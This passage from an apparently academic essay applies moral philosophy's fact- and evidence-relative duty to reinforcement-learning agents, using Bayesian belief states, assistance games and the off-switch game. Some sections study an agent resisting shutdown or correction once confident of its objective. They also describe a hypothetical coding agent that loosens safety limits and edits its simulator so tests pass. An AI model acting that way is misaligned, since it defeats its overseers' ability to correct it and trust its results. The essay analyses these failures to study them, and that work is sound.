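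Ramírez Abarca and Broersen don't ask whether a trained system would satisfy that assumption, and the unstable probabilities in Smolin and Wilder's tests suggest that it may not. If one piece of reasoning leaves a model 85% confident that the miners are in shaft A and another leaves it 95% confident, the two figures fall on either side of the 90% threshold, so what the model ought to do by expected value changes.

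## How trained agents act when unsure of the facts

To maximise expected value, an agent needs a probability for each way the world might be. An agent that sees only part of its situation has to get these probabilities from what it observes. The standard model of this problem in reinforcement learning is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which rewards depend on a hidden state and the agent sees only clues to it.

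### Updating a belief state

Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, sets out the simplest version, with a single choice. The agent starts with a probability p(s) for each possible state s. It also knows p(o | s), how likely it would be to observe o if the state were s. After observing o, it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(s | o) = p(s) × p(o | s) ÷ [sum of p(s′) × p(o | s′) over every possible state s′]

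If u(s, a) is the value of doing a in state s, the agent should then choose the act a with the highest expected value:

U(a | o) = sum of p(s | o) × u(s, a) over every possible state s

Suppose the rescuers in the miners case leave the decision to a trained agent with a microphone in shaft A. The microphone picks up knocking in 80% of readings if the miners are there, and in 20% if they aren't, because of falling rocks. The agent starts with a probability of 50% for each shaft and hears knocking. The probability that the miners are in A rises to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%. Blocking A would save eight miners on average, while blocking neither saves nine, so the agent should leave both shafts open. If a second, independent reading also picks up knocking, the probability rises to 94%. Blocking A then saves 9.4 miners on average, so the agent should block it. A silent third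 reading would bring the probability back down to 80%.

The agent doesn't have to store the readings, because the updated probability contains everything in them that matters for the choice. According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), the same is true of longer tasks, in which the agent acts many times and the world changes. At each step the agent predicts how the state will have changed, then corrects the prediction using its new observation. The best policy chooses the action with the highest expected total reward given the resulting belief state. That total includes later rewards, which the agent can increase by using what it learns along the way.

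Agents often cannot compute that policy exactly. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, no known method is efficient in general, and for tasks without such a limit, no method can work in every case. Real agents therefore have to approximate. *Belief-State Engine* is not about duty, but these limits also matter for evidence-relative duty. If an agent always ought to follow the exact best policy for its evidence, it will often have duties that nobody can work out, which was a complaint against fact-relative duty. Zimmerman can avoid this problem if the standard for the "most reasonable" act takes account of limits on calculation.

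### Learning it from rewards

Trial and error favours the same choices as Bayes' rule, even if nobody programs the agent to use the rule. Suppose trainers put the rescue agent through 1,000 simulated floods, with the miners in A in half of them, and give it a point for every miner saved. Both readings pick up knocking in about 320 of the floods with miners in A and 20 of those with miners in B. The agent can't tell these 340 floods apart, so it needs one response for all of them. Blocking A earns 3,200 points and blocking neither earns 3,060. If the agent gets only one reading, it hears knocking in 400 floods with miners in A and 100 with miners in B. Blocking A then earns 4,000 points and blocking neither earns 4,500. The best-scoring choices match those of Bayes' rule because, among the training floods that produce a given observation, the share with miners in A equals the probability that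 Bayes' rule would give.

The trainers in this example reward only actual rescues, yet the policy that scores best follows the evidence, because a policy can respond only to what the agent observes. Similarly, scoring the library's agent on arrivals or on its choice of carrier should produce much the same policy over enough parcels.

A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it earns the highest expected reward given the starting probabilities and the observations so far. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that training a policy on many tasks and testing it on a new one is the problem of approximating the Bayes-optimal policy.

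*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained neural networks with Bayes-optimal agents on 14 families of small tasks where the optimal behaviour could be calculated. In ten, a network had to predict the next item in a random sequence, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Every 20-step episode used a newly drawn coin or pair of machines. The networks had memory but no built-in method for handling probabilities. After training, their predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal agent, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

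Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states with the records that a Bayes-optimal agent would keep, and found a good but incomplete match. For example, the networks may store "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads" differently, although only the number of heads matters. This internal evidence is weaker than the behavioural evidence, because untrained networks often did about as well on one of the two measures. A possible reason is that large random networks tend to keep a trace of everything they receive. The behavioural result is also limited to cases where the network can represent the best policy and training finds it, and Mikulik and colleagues warn that harder tasks may not meet these conditions.

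Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an approximate model of how its actions change the world. Their method gives the agent a choice between two goals and infers from its action which goal the agent is more likely to achieve. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that don't, but notes that if every state looked the same, the best policy might not depend on how the world works. Even where the theorem applies, this kind of model is only part of what a belief state requires, since a rescue agent could know exactly how floodwater moves without knowing where the miners are.

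### Ignorance that training hides

An agent can also be unsure of the facts when it can observe all the information it needs. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. During training it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. A new zoo's map also shows where the otters are, but the robot may misread it because it hasn't seen enough maps. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

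Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name the item of clothing in each of 10,000 pictures. Each wrong guess brought a penalty and another try. The best policy for pictures the agent has already learned is to give the right label immediately, so it never learned what to do after a mistake. When it got a new picture wrong, it kept giving the same wrong answer. A version that ruled out each failed guess did just as well in training and better on new pictures.

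As a partial remedy, they trained four policies on overlapping samples of 200 game levels and penalised them for disagreeing. On new levels, the combined policy beat a standard method in three games and matched it in a fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, the standard method's policy did worse on new mazes than it had before training. This is compatible with Mikulik and colleagues' result, because their networks got a fresh task in every episode and couldn't learn a fixed set of answers.

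One of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs has the same structure as Jackson's drug case, although they don't mention him. In the proof, an agent has three possible actions and thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two worlds.

| | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Staying is the best choice on the agent's evidence but isn't best in either world. A designer therefore can't build the right policy by finding the best action for each possible world and choosing among those, because that would exclude staying. The proof assumes that the agent can't remember earlier rewards. If it could, it might switch once to find out which world it is in.

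### The same beliefs with different choices

Mikulik and colleagues worked with an older type of network. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, studied transformers, the type behind current language models. They call it "agentic in-context learning" when such a model adapts to a task using only the growing record of its own actions and their results, while its internal settings stay fixed.

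In Wu and colleagues' main task, the model has to identify a hidden target from four candidates. It can call any of six tools, each of which returns one of three results. Each call uses up part of a budget and slightly reduces the final reward, which the model gets only if its answer is correct. The instructions give the starting probabilities, how much of the budget each tool uses and how likely each result is for each target, but the model has to update the probabilities itself. The researchers changed these details in every episode, so no fixed routine would work.

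They compared the trained models with four reference rules. All four update probabilities by Bayes' rule, but they differ in how they choose actions:

- **Full planning** considers every possible sequence of later calls and results, and maximises the expected final reward.
- **The one-step rule**, known as the knowledge gradient, values a call as if the model had to answer straight after it.
- **The entropy rule** picks the tool that most reduces overall uncertainty for its cost.
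- **The fixed plan** chooses all its calls in advance, though its final answer takes the results into account.

They also used four kinds of supervision. *Outcome reward* depends only on the final answer and the cost of reaching it. *One-step process reward* scores each action only by its immediate progress. *Outcome-preserving process reward* adds scores for intermediate steps without changing the best policy. *Distillation* trains the model to copy a slightly softened form of the full-planning rule.

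Wu and colleagues then measured how far each model's action probabilities were from each rule's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They used 4,096 situations chosen because the rules gave different results in them.

| Supervision | Full planning | One-step rule | Entropy rule | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.043 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| One-step process reward | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
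| Outcome-preserving process reward | 0.046 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| Distillation | 0.018 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

Outcome-trained models came close to the full-planning rule without ever seeing it when their rewards favoured it. Models trained with the one-step reward behaved more short-sightedly. In 1,024 situations where full planning and the one-step rule differed clearly on the best action, the outcome-trained models agreed with full planning 89% of the time, compared with 11% for the models trained with the one-step reward.

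When Wu and colleagues used probes to read the updated probabilities from the models' internal activity, the short-sighted models' beliefs were about as accurate as the other group's. The supervision had changed how the models used their evidence but had hardly affected how well they tracked it. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues gave actions increasing credit for later progress, and agreement with full planning rose from 7% to 88%.

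Wu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with a small pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and descriptions in ordinary English. When trained with outcome reward, the model was closer to full planning (a distance of 0.131) than to the one-step rule (0.191). With one-step reward, it was closer to the one-step rule (0.114) than to full planning (0.268). The pattern held when they reworded the instructions. These distances are larger than in the main comparison, so the language model only roughly followed either rule. Wu and colleagues also caution that the nearest rule on their list may not be the calculation a model performs. The task is also unusually well specified, since an agent browsing the web doesn't get a table of how reliable each page is.

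### Bad matches, misplaced confidence and caution

The situations an agent faces can differ from those it was trained on. Simeone distinguishes a change in how often each state occurs from a change in how observations depend on the state. As an example of the second kind, suppose the rescue agent goes to a mine where the pumps cause knocking in 60% of readings when shaft A is empty. After two knocks, the probability that the miners are in A is only 64%, but the agent still acts as if it were 94%. It blocks A and saves 6.4 miners on average, instead of the nine it would save by blocking neither shaft.

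Whether the agent has breached an evidence-relative duty depends on what its evidence includes. If it could hear the pumps, there is a good case that it should have allowed for them. If nothing it observed suggested a change, it may have done what its evidence supported. This is Zimmerman's unanswered question about which evidence is "available". A similar doubt applies to one check in which Wu and colleagues swapped the tools' descriptions without changing the tools. Every model's rewards collapsed, and its choices moved far from all the reference rules. This shows that the models relied on the descriptions, which was reasonable if nothing revealed that the descriptions were false.

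An agent's confidence can also be wrong when its surroundings haven't changed. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, the events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. Suppose the rescue agent reports a 95% probability that the miners are in A in cases where they are there only 85% of the time. It will block A and save 8.5 miners on average, when it could have saved nine.

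Good calibration isn't enough, however, because an agent with an excellent record can still ignore evidence it has, as Jill would if she ignored the test results on her desk. If the miners are in each shaft half the time, an agent that always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it will leave both shafts open however much knocking it hears. Simeone shows that acting on a calibrated prediction is the best policy for an agent that knows nothing else, but only on average.

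Language-model agents can also lose track of their uncertainty because, according to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems store conclusions from noisy observations as if they were settled facts. If the rescue agent heard one knock and recorded "the miners are in A", it would later block A, even though the evidence made that location only 80% likely.

Even an agent with perfect probabilities must decide how much risk to accept. Simeone describes a cautious agent that ranks acts by the result it can count on with, say, 95% probability, known as the *value-at-risk*. After two knocks, blocking A has a 94% chance of saving all ten miners. That is below 95%, so the agent can't count on saving anyone by blocking A. It leaves both shafts open instead, which guarantees saving nine, although blocking A has the higher expected value. If it required only 90%, it would block A. This rule doesn't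 measure how bad the remaining cases are, and Simeone suggests also looking at the average result in the worst cases.

Ordinary training doesn't produce this kind of caution. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that agents trained for the highest average reward are indifferent to risk and to whether the probabilities are known or guessed. Changes to the training made agents sensitive to both. A designer who trains for average reward has therefore taken a side on Sepielli's question of whether people should be more averse to risk.

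### What "right" means for a trained agent

Knoks and Slavkovik propose a way to apply moral terms to reinforcement learning. They start by treating the reward as the agent's own interest. An act is good in a state if it brings a positive reward there, and bad if it brings a negative one. They say that an act is *right* in a state, and that the agent ought to do it, insofar as it is part of the *optimal policy*, the policy that earns the most reward overall. They define "right" by overall reward because an act that brings a negative reward now may lead to greater rewards later.

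They are less sure whether to treat rewards as reasons to act. A promise and a risk of harm are different kinds of reason, and a reward is a single number that can't show which kind is involved.

Knoks and Slavkovik argue that moral judgments require a separate reward function, because what is best for an agent may be morally wrong. They apply this requirement to a Pac-Man player that Noothigattu and colleagues trained to avoid eating ghosts. The player's "ethical" training mixed ordinary game rewards with penalties for eating ghosts. They conclude that its acts can't properly be called morally right or wrong, because no distinct moral standard applies to them.

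The paper mentions that an agent may see its state only partly, but its definition of right acts doesn't address this, which makes the definition ambiguous. Suppose the miners are in shaft A and the rescue agent has heard one knock. If the optimal policy is the best one for the actual state, the agent's duty is fact-relative and it ought to block A. If the optimal policy is the best one the agent could follow using its observations, the duty is evidence-relative and the agent ought to leave both shafts open.

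Technical writing about reinforcement learning uses "optimal" both for the best policy given the facts and for the best policy given the agent's evidence. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a racing driver who doesn't know how slippery the track is. The Bayes-optimal policy is to brake a few times at first to test the surface, which makes the first laps slower than under the "optimal policy" for that track. In Ghosh and colleagues' example, the best policy given the agent's evidence is to stay put, even though the agent knows that staying is not part of the optimal policy in any world it might be in.

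Knoks and Slavkovik could remove the ambiguity by treating the agent's belief state as its state, a standard conversion that *Belief-State Engine* describes. Their definition would then apply unchanged and make duty evidence-relative. But they would have to say where the starting probabilities come from. If these are just the frequencies in training, an agent trained on unrepresentative mines could act rightly whenever it followed its training, even if that training was a poor guide to the mine it was in.

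The choice between a fact-relative and an evidence-relative standard also affects how people investigate failures. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) recommends giving an agent an explicit belief state, partly so that investigators can tell whether it had a false belief or made a poor decision. On a fact-relative standard, either could explain why the agent did the wrong thing. On an evidence-relative standard, a false belief isn't a fault in itself, because an agent that reasons perfectly can still be misled, for example by two knocks from falling rocks. Investigators would therefore also have to check whether the agent's observations supported the belief.

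## How agents act when unsure of their objective

An agent can know its surroundings perfectly and still be unsure what it is supposed to achieve. The library's agent, for example, may not know whether speed or cost matters more. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent has no such doubt, because it treats the reward its trainers wrote as the definition of its task. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed designs in which the agent treats the reward, and anything else people say or do, only as evidence of what its *principal* (the person or organisation it works for) wants.

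### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who is building a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that maximises this reward may drive into it.

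The robot they propose works backwards from the reward Alice wrote to the rewards she might have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own real standards, in the settings they have in mind. It then applies Bayes' rule:

p(true reward | stated reward) is proportional to p(true reward) × p(stated reward | true reward)

Suppose the robot thinks lava may be either harmless or disastrous. There was no lava in training, so Alice's stated reward would have worked equally well during training in either case. Her writing it therefore doesn't change either probability, and the robot remains unsure about lava. But if she had really preferred grass to dirt, her reward would have produced bad routes in training, so the robot can more or less rule that out.

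Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, with no lava on the training maps and 5% lava on the test maps. Robots that combined the inference with cautious planning entered lava less often than robots that maximised the stated reward. This held even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 numerical readings for each square. The method worked less well when the robots saw only the output of a classifier that was trained on dirt, grass and targets and sometimes labelled lava as a target. It also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the rewards the robot considers.

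### Assistance games

A year earlier, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had described a more interactive kind of *assistance game*. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what they want, but the robot starts with only probabilities about it. If the robot sees someone making coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

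When a person and a robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, they make paperclips and staples. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each item is worth 1. If the robot assumes that people simply make what they value most, it will infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It will then act on the average of the remaining values of θ, 0.25, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to this person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, which are worth 50. The person therefore gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Once the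 person and the robot both take this into account, the person should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

In simulated navigation tasks with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that collected as much reward as possible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies for such a game amounts to solving a partially observable Markov decision process whose hidden state includes the person's preferences. To act well, the robot needs to track only the current state of the world and the probabilities it assigns to the person's possible preferences. Mathematically, an unknown objective is therefore another hidden fact, like the location of the miners.

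*AssistanceZero* (2025) credits Fern and colleagues with introducing assistance games. These games are hard to solve when people might have many different goals. The paper uses an environment with about 10^400 possible goals, to come closer to the variety that real users have. No agent could update its probabilities for that many goals one at a time, so the method builds on techniques for solving large games and for modelling how people behave.

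### When uncertainty changes nothing

If an agent maximises expected reward and can't learn anything more about its objective, being unsure of that objective makes no difference to how it acts, so the agent is no more careful than one that is sure.

Let p(θ) be the probability that the true objective is θ, and R(s, a; θ) the reward for doing a in state s if it is. Let d(s, a) be how often, on average, a policy does a in state s. The policy's expected reward is then

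sum over θ of p(θ) × [sum over s and a of d(s, a) × R(s, a; θ)]

If the agent gets no clues about θ, and θ doesn't affect how the world changes, d(s, a) is the same whatever θ is. The order of the sums can therefore be swapped:

sum over s and a of d(s, a) × [sum over θ of p(θ) × R(s, a; θ)]

The expression in the second pair of brackets is the average reward for doing a in state s. So an agent that is unsure of its objective has the same best policy as an agent that is certain its objective is that average. This is why the robot in the office could treat θ as 0.25 once the person had finished.

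Suppose the library's agent thinks its principal is equally likely to care about speed or cost.

| | Value if the library wants speed | Value if it wants low cost | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express courier | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Economy post | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Standard post | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The agent should choose standard post, although it knows that the library would prefer one of the other two. This is Jackson's drug case, except that the agent is unsure of the principal's wishes rather than the facts about the options. An agent that was certain the library valued standard post at 8 and the others at 5 would make the same choice. The two agents differ only if they can learn something first, because finding out what the library wants would gain the uncertain agent 2 points and the certain agent nothing.

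Averaging can also make an uncertain agent reckless. If lava's true reward is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, its average is 0, which is better than a small penalty for crossing grass. A robot that maximises average reward will therefore drive through the lava. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot draw a sample of possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. They acknowledge that this robot also avoids unfamiliar things that might be very good, such as a giant pot of gold.

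Another problem with planning for the worst case is that the robot's choice can depend on where each possible reward's zero is set. Suppose that on one possible reward route 1 is worth 10 and route 2 is worth 0, while on another route 1 is worth −1 and route 2 is worth 0. The cautious robot takes route 2, because its worst score is 0 and route 1's is −1. Now add 20 to both routes on the second reward. Route 2 still scores higher on that reward by the same amount, but the robot switches to route 1, whose worst score is now 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had to measure every possible reward against a common reference point. Of the several they tried, the robot's average behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

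### The off-switch game

When an agent can learn more, its uncertainty can give it a reason to defer to people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that could stop a person from switching it off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop the person, since it can't achieve the goal while it is off. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

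Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the act is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Waiting for a person who knows the act's true value is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person will veto the act whenever it is bad.

The robot gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. The robot waits because the person's decision gives it information about what the person wants, so it doesn't need to value obedience.

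The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Let p be the robot's probability that the act is good, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the act is good or bad. Acting at once has an expected value of 10(2p − 1), and waiting has an expected value of 10(p − e).

| Probability that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
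|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these stakes, a robot that thinks the act is probably good should wait only if the person's chance of error is lower than the chance that the act is bad. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the robot does better to act at once even in the first row, since waiting is then worth only 1. The switch could still stop the robot, as lightning could, but being stopped would give the robot no information about whether the act is good.

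Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the same two factors still trade off against each other. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

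### When the agent becomes sure

One objection is that this kind of deference doesn't last. The agent defers because it has something to learn from people, and its designers want it to learn. As it becomes surer of its objective, it has less reason to defer even to a careful person, much as the car has little reason to obey the toddler. In the last row of the table, the robot loses a point by letting someone who errs 10% of the time decide.

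Becoming certain of its objective may do no harm if the agent is right, but it can also become certain of the wrong one. Suppose the library's agent considers only speed and cost as possible objectives, while the library cares most about its readers' privacy. As evidence comes in, the agent may become almost certain that the library wants low cost, because it has no better explanation for what it sees. If a librarian then stops it from opening letters, the agent will treat the librarian as mistaken about cost.

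Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer a partial reply. An agent that knows exactly what a person wants may still lack a fact the person has, and so may choose something the person knows would be disastrous. An agent that understands this has a reason to wait even when it is certain of the objective. But it has that reason only if it thinks the person may know something it doesn't, which becomes less likely as its knowledge of the world improves.

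Designers could also build the agent to always stay unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies will defer more and be less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They recommend making the agent's uncertainty accurate, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't help with the library's agent, because its designers didn't know they had left privacy out.

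*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version of the off-switch problem in which the person first sends the robot some information about their preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the person is perfectly rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper leaves open whether designers could choose starting probabilities that favour deferring to people.

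The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about its objective only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. Together, the replies show that an agent may keep deferring for a long time, but not that it always will. None of these papers discusses duty, but a robot that resists a sound correction may still be doing what it ought to do given the probabilities it assigns. That is a reason not to judge the robot only by those probabilities.

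### Objectives fixed in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model an agent that is certain of its objective. It knows its environment thoroughly and maximises whatever reward its designers specified. The reward is "consequentialist", meaning it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. They imagine a coding agent that manages software for a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

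Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that are ignorant in different ways. One, whose behaviour has nothing to do with the world or with anyone's wishes, will probably just fall over, which is useless but safe. The other is supremely capable but maximises an arbitrary reward, and may rearrange the whole world to get it. The researchers call performance catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the two robots' levels of performance. In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence, since random behaviour is safe.

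They then prove a lower limit on how much information about the designers' wishes a reward must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

information needed ≥ (1 ÷ q) × D

Here q is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. D measures how far the safety threshold is from the value of pursuing an arbitrary reward. The formula includes 1 ÷ q because any one safe outcome the designers identify may turn out to be impossible, so they also need a long list of alternatives.

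The difficulty of this depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary reward is 0.001 and q is one in a million, then D is about 4 bits and the designers need at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and that the designers might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would make the task hopeless.

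The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes within a group share the same value, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. Real preferences have much more structure, and the paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work.

Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting how hard the agent optimises. They prove that, under a mild condition, a suitably restrained agent with even a little information about its designers' wishes can do better than an uninformed one. They also suggest letting the agent keep revising its objective as it receives feedback, asks questions and observes the world, as the robot in an assistance game does. The theorem about fixed objectives is a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't cover an agent that revises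 its objective, so it doesn't show that such an agent would be safe.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later proposed a different way to measure catastrophe. They had come to think that a definition shouldn't depend on guesses about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. They now use the *baseline value*, which is how well things go if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value*, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In the building game Minecraft, the baseline value might be that of a city a player has spent years improving, and the orthogonal value that of a world of randomly placed blocks. A city of giant spiders would be even worse for a designer who fears spiders, but only a malicious agent would build one.

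Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if it is no better than

η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one small example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of what people had achieved or could expect, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5. An agent that scores 7.7 has done only minor harm, comparable to knocking over a vase.

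These values are averages weighted by somebody's probabilities, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the probabilities should be those of the designer or a third party, not the agent. The agent's probabilities are part of its design, so if they were used to evaluate the agent, a flaw in the design could also distort the evaluation. The paper isn't about duty, but the same argument counts against judging an agent's conduct only by the agent's own beliefs.

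### Facts about what people want

A principal's wishes are ordinarily facts, so Prichard's question applies to them directly. Suppose the library wants speed, the agent believes the library wants low cost, and the library's emails, which the agent has but hasn't read carefully, leave the two equally likely. On the values given earlier, the agent's fact-relative duty is to send the book by express courier, its belief-relative duty is to use economy post, and its evidence-relative duty is to use standard post. The agent is in the same position as Jill with her three drugs. Assistance games reward the robot according to what the person really wants, but its best available policy follows the evidence, as with the rescue agent.

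This parallel requires the principal to have a definite preference. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people act at least roughly as if they were maximising some measure of value, even if they can't write it down. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* assumes that designers could spell out their preferences given enough time. But a librarian who has never thought about speed and cost may not have a preference yet, and asking her may lead her to form one. In that case, the agent can't be right or wrong about her preference until she answers.

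Whether it would be right to open readers' letters is a moral question, which the agent cannot settle by learning what the library wants. On Ross's final view, an agent's duty depends on its opinions about moral questions as well as its opinions about the facts. Some later philosophers have looked for a less extreme way to account for moral doubt.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known proposal treats moral theories much like possible states of the world. A theory's *choiceworthiness* score for an act is how good the act is according to that theory. The agent weights each score by its confidence in the theory and adds up the results:

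expected choiceworthiness of a = sum over theories of [confidence in the theory × the theory's score for a]

Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, explains the appeal of this rule before rejecting it. Suppose someone is 51% confident that having an abortion would be slightly better than not having one, and 49% confident that it would be monstrous. Following the more probable view would ignore how much more is at stake if the other view is right. Sepielli, who wants people to try to do what is valuable when they are unsure of the facts, has also defended a version of this rule for moral uncertainty.

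Hedden's main objection is that theories have no common scale. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness, which is now x. The policy is a gain of 6 billion x under a theory based on total happiness, but a loss of half of x under one based on average happiness. If these figures go straight into the formula, someone should support the policy unless she is more than 99.99999999% confident in the second theory. She could multiply the second theory's scores by some large number, but neither theory determines which number to use. Each theory determines only the ranking of the options and the relative sizes of the differences between them, so any multiplier is equally consistent with it.

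Some theories don't fit the formula. Many people think giving money to charity is admirable but optional. If the formula scores donating above saving the money, it makes donating a duty. If it scores them equally, the slightest confidence in a theory that favours saving will make saving a duty. A theory that forbids any risk of murder, whatever the benefit, is also hard to fit. No finite penalty for murder would rule out every risk, but an infinite penalty would outweigh every other theory in which the person had any confidence.

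### Hedden's denial

Hedden tentatively draws a more radical conclusion. He accepts that there may be one "ought" that depends on the facts and another that depends on the agent's beliefs about them, but he doubts that any important "ought" depends on the agent's moral uncertainty. On his view, what people ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, whatever they believe about morality.

He considers three reasons for having an "ought" that takes account of factual ignorance, and argues that none of them carries over to moral ignorance. People often can't find out the relevant facts, but he thinks it plausible that basic moral truths can be known by reasoning alone, in which case everyone can in principle find them out. People who don't know the facts need guidance, but he thinks a good person cares about honesty and other people's welfare, and that there is something objectionable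 about hedging to minimise one's expected wrongdoing. Finally, factual ignorance usually excuses people, whereas it is doubtful that moral ignorance does. Even if it does, an excuse doesn't require a special "ought". A brutal upbringing may partly excuse a violent man, but there is no sense in which he ought to have been violent.

The last point is convincing. The first is weaker, because being able to work something out in principle may not help someone who has to act today. A reasonable standard already makes some allowance for policies that are too hard to calculate, so Hedden would need to explain why it shouldn't also allow for difficult moral questions. He could answer that agents can agree on how to approximate a calculation, while his own objections suggest that there is no agreed way to approximate an answer to a moral question.

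Hedden is writing about people, and his worry about hedging concerns their motives. It has less force against engineers choosing a reward for a machine, since they may care about the people the machine will affect and still not know which theory to build in. But his claim about duty would still apply to them, so if one theory is true, they ought to build it in even if they are unsure which one it is.

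### Moral theories that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tried to train agents on several moral theories at once. Each theory has its own reward function, and the designers set their confidence in each theory. When the theories share a scale, the agent can maximise the sum of their rewards weighted by confidence, which is again expected choiceworthiness. When they don't, Ecoffet and Lehman think each theory's influence should depend only on the designers' confidence in it, and they tested two voting systems designed to achieve this.

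In *Nash voting*, each theory has a limited supply of votes to cast for or against actions during a task, and learns to cast them in whatever way best serves its own goals. Its votes count in proportion to the designers' confidence in it. *Variance voting* prevents tactical voting by using each theory's actual scores for the available actions, rescaled so that every theory's scores have the same average spread across the situations the agent meets.

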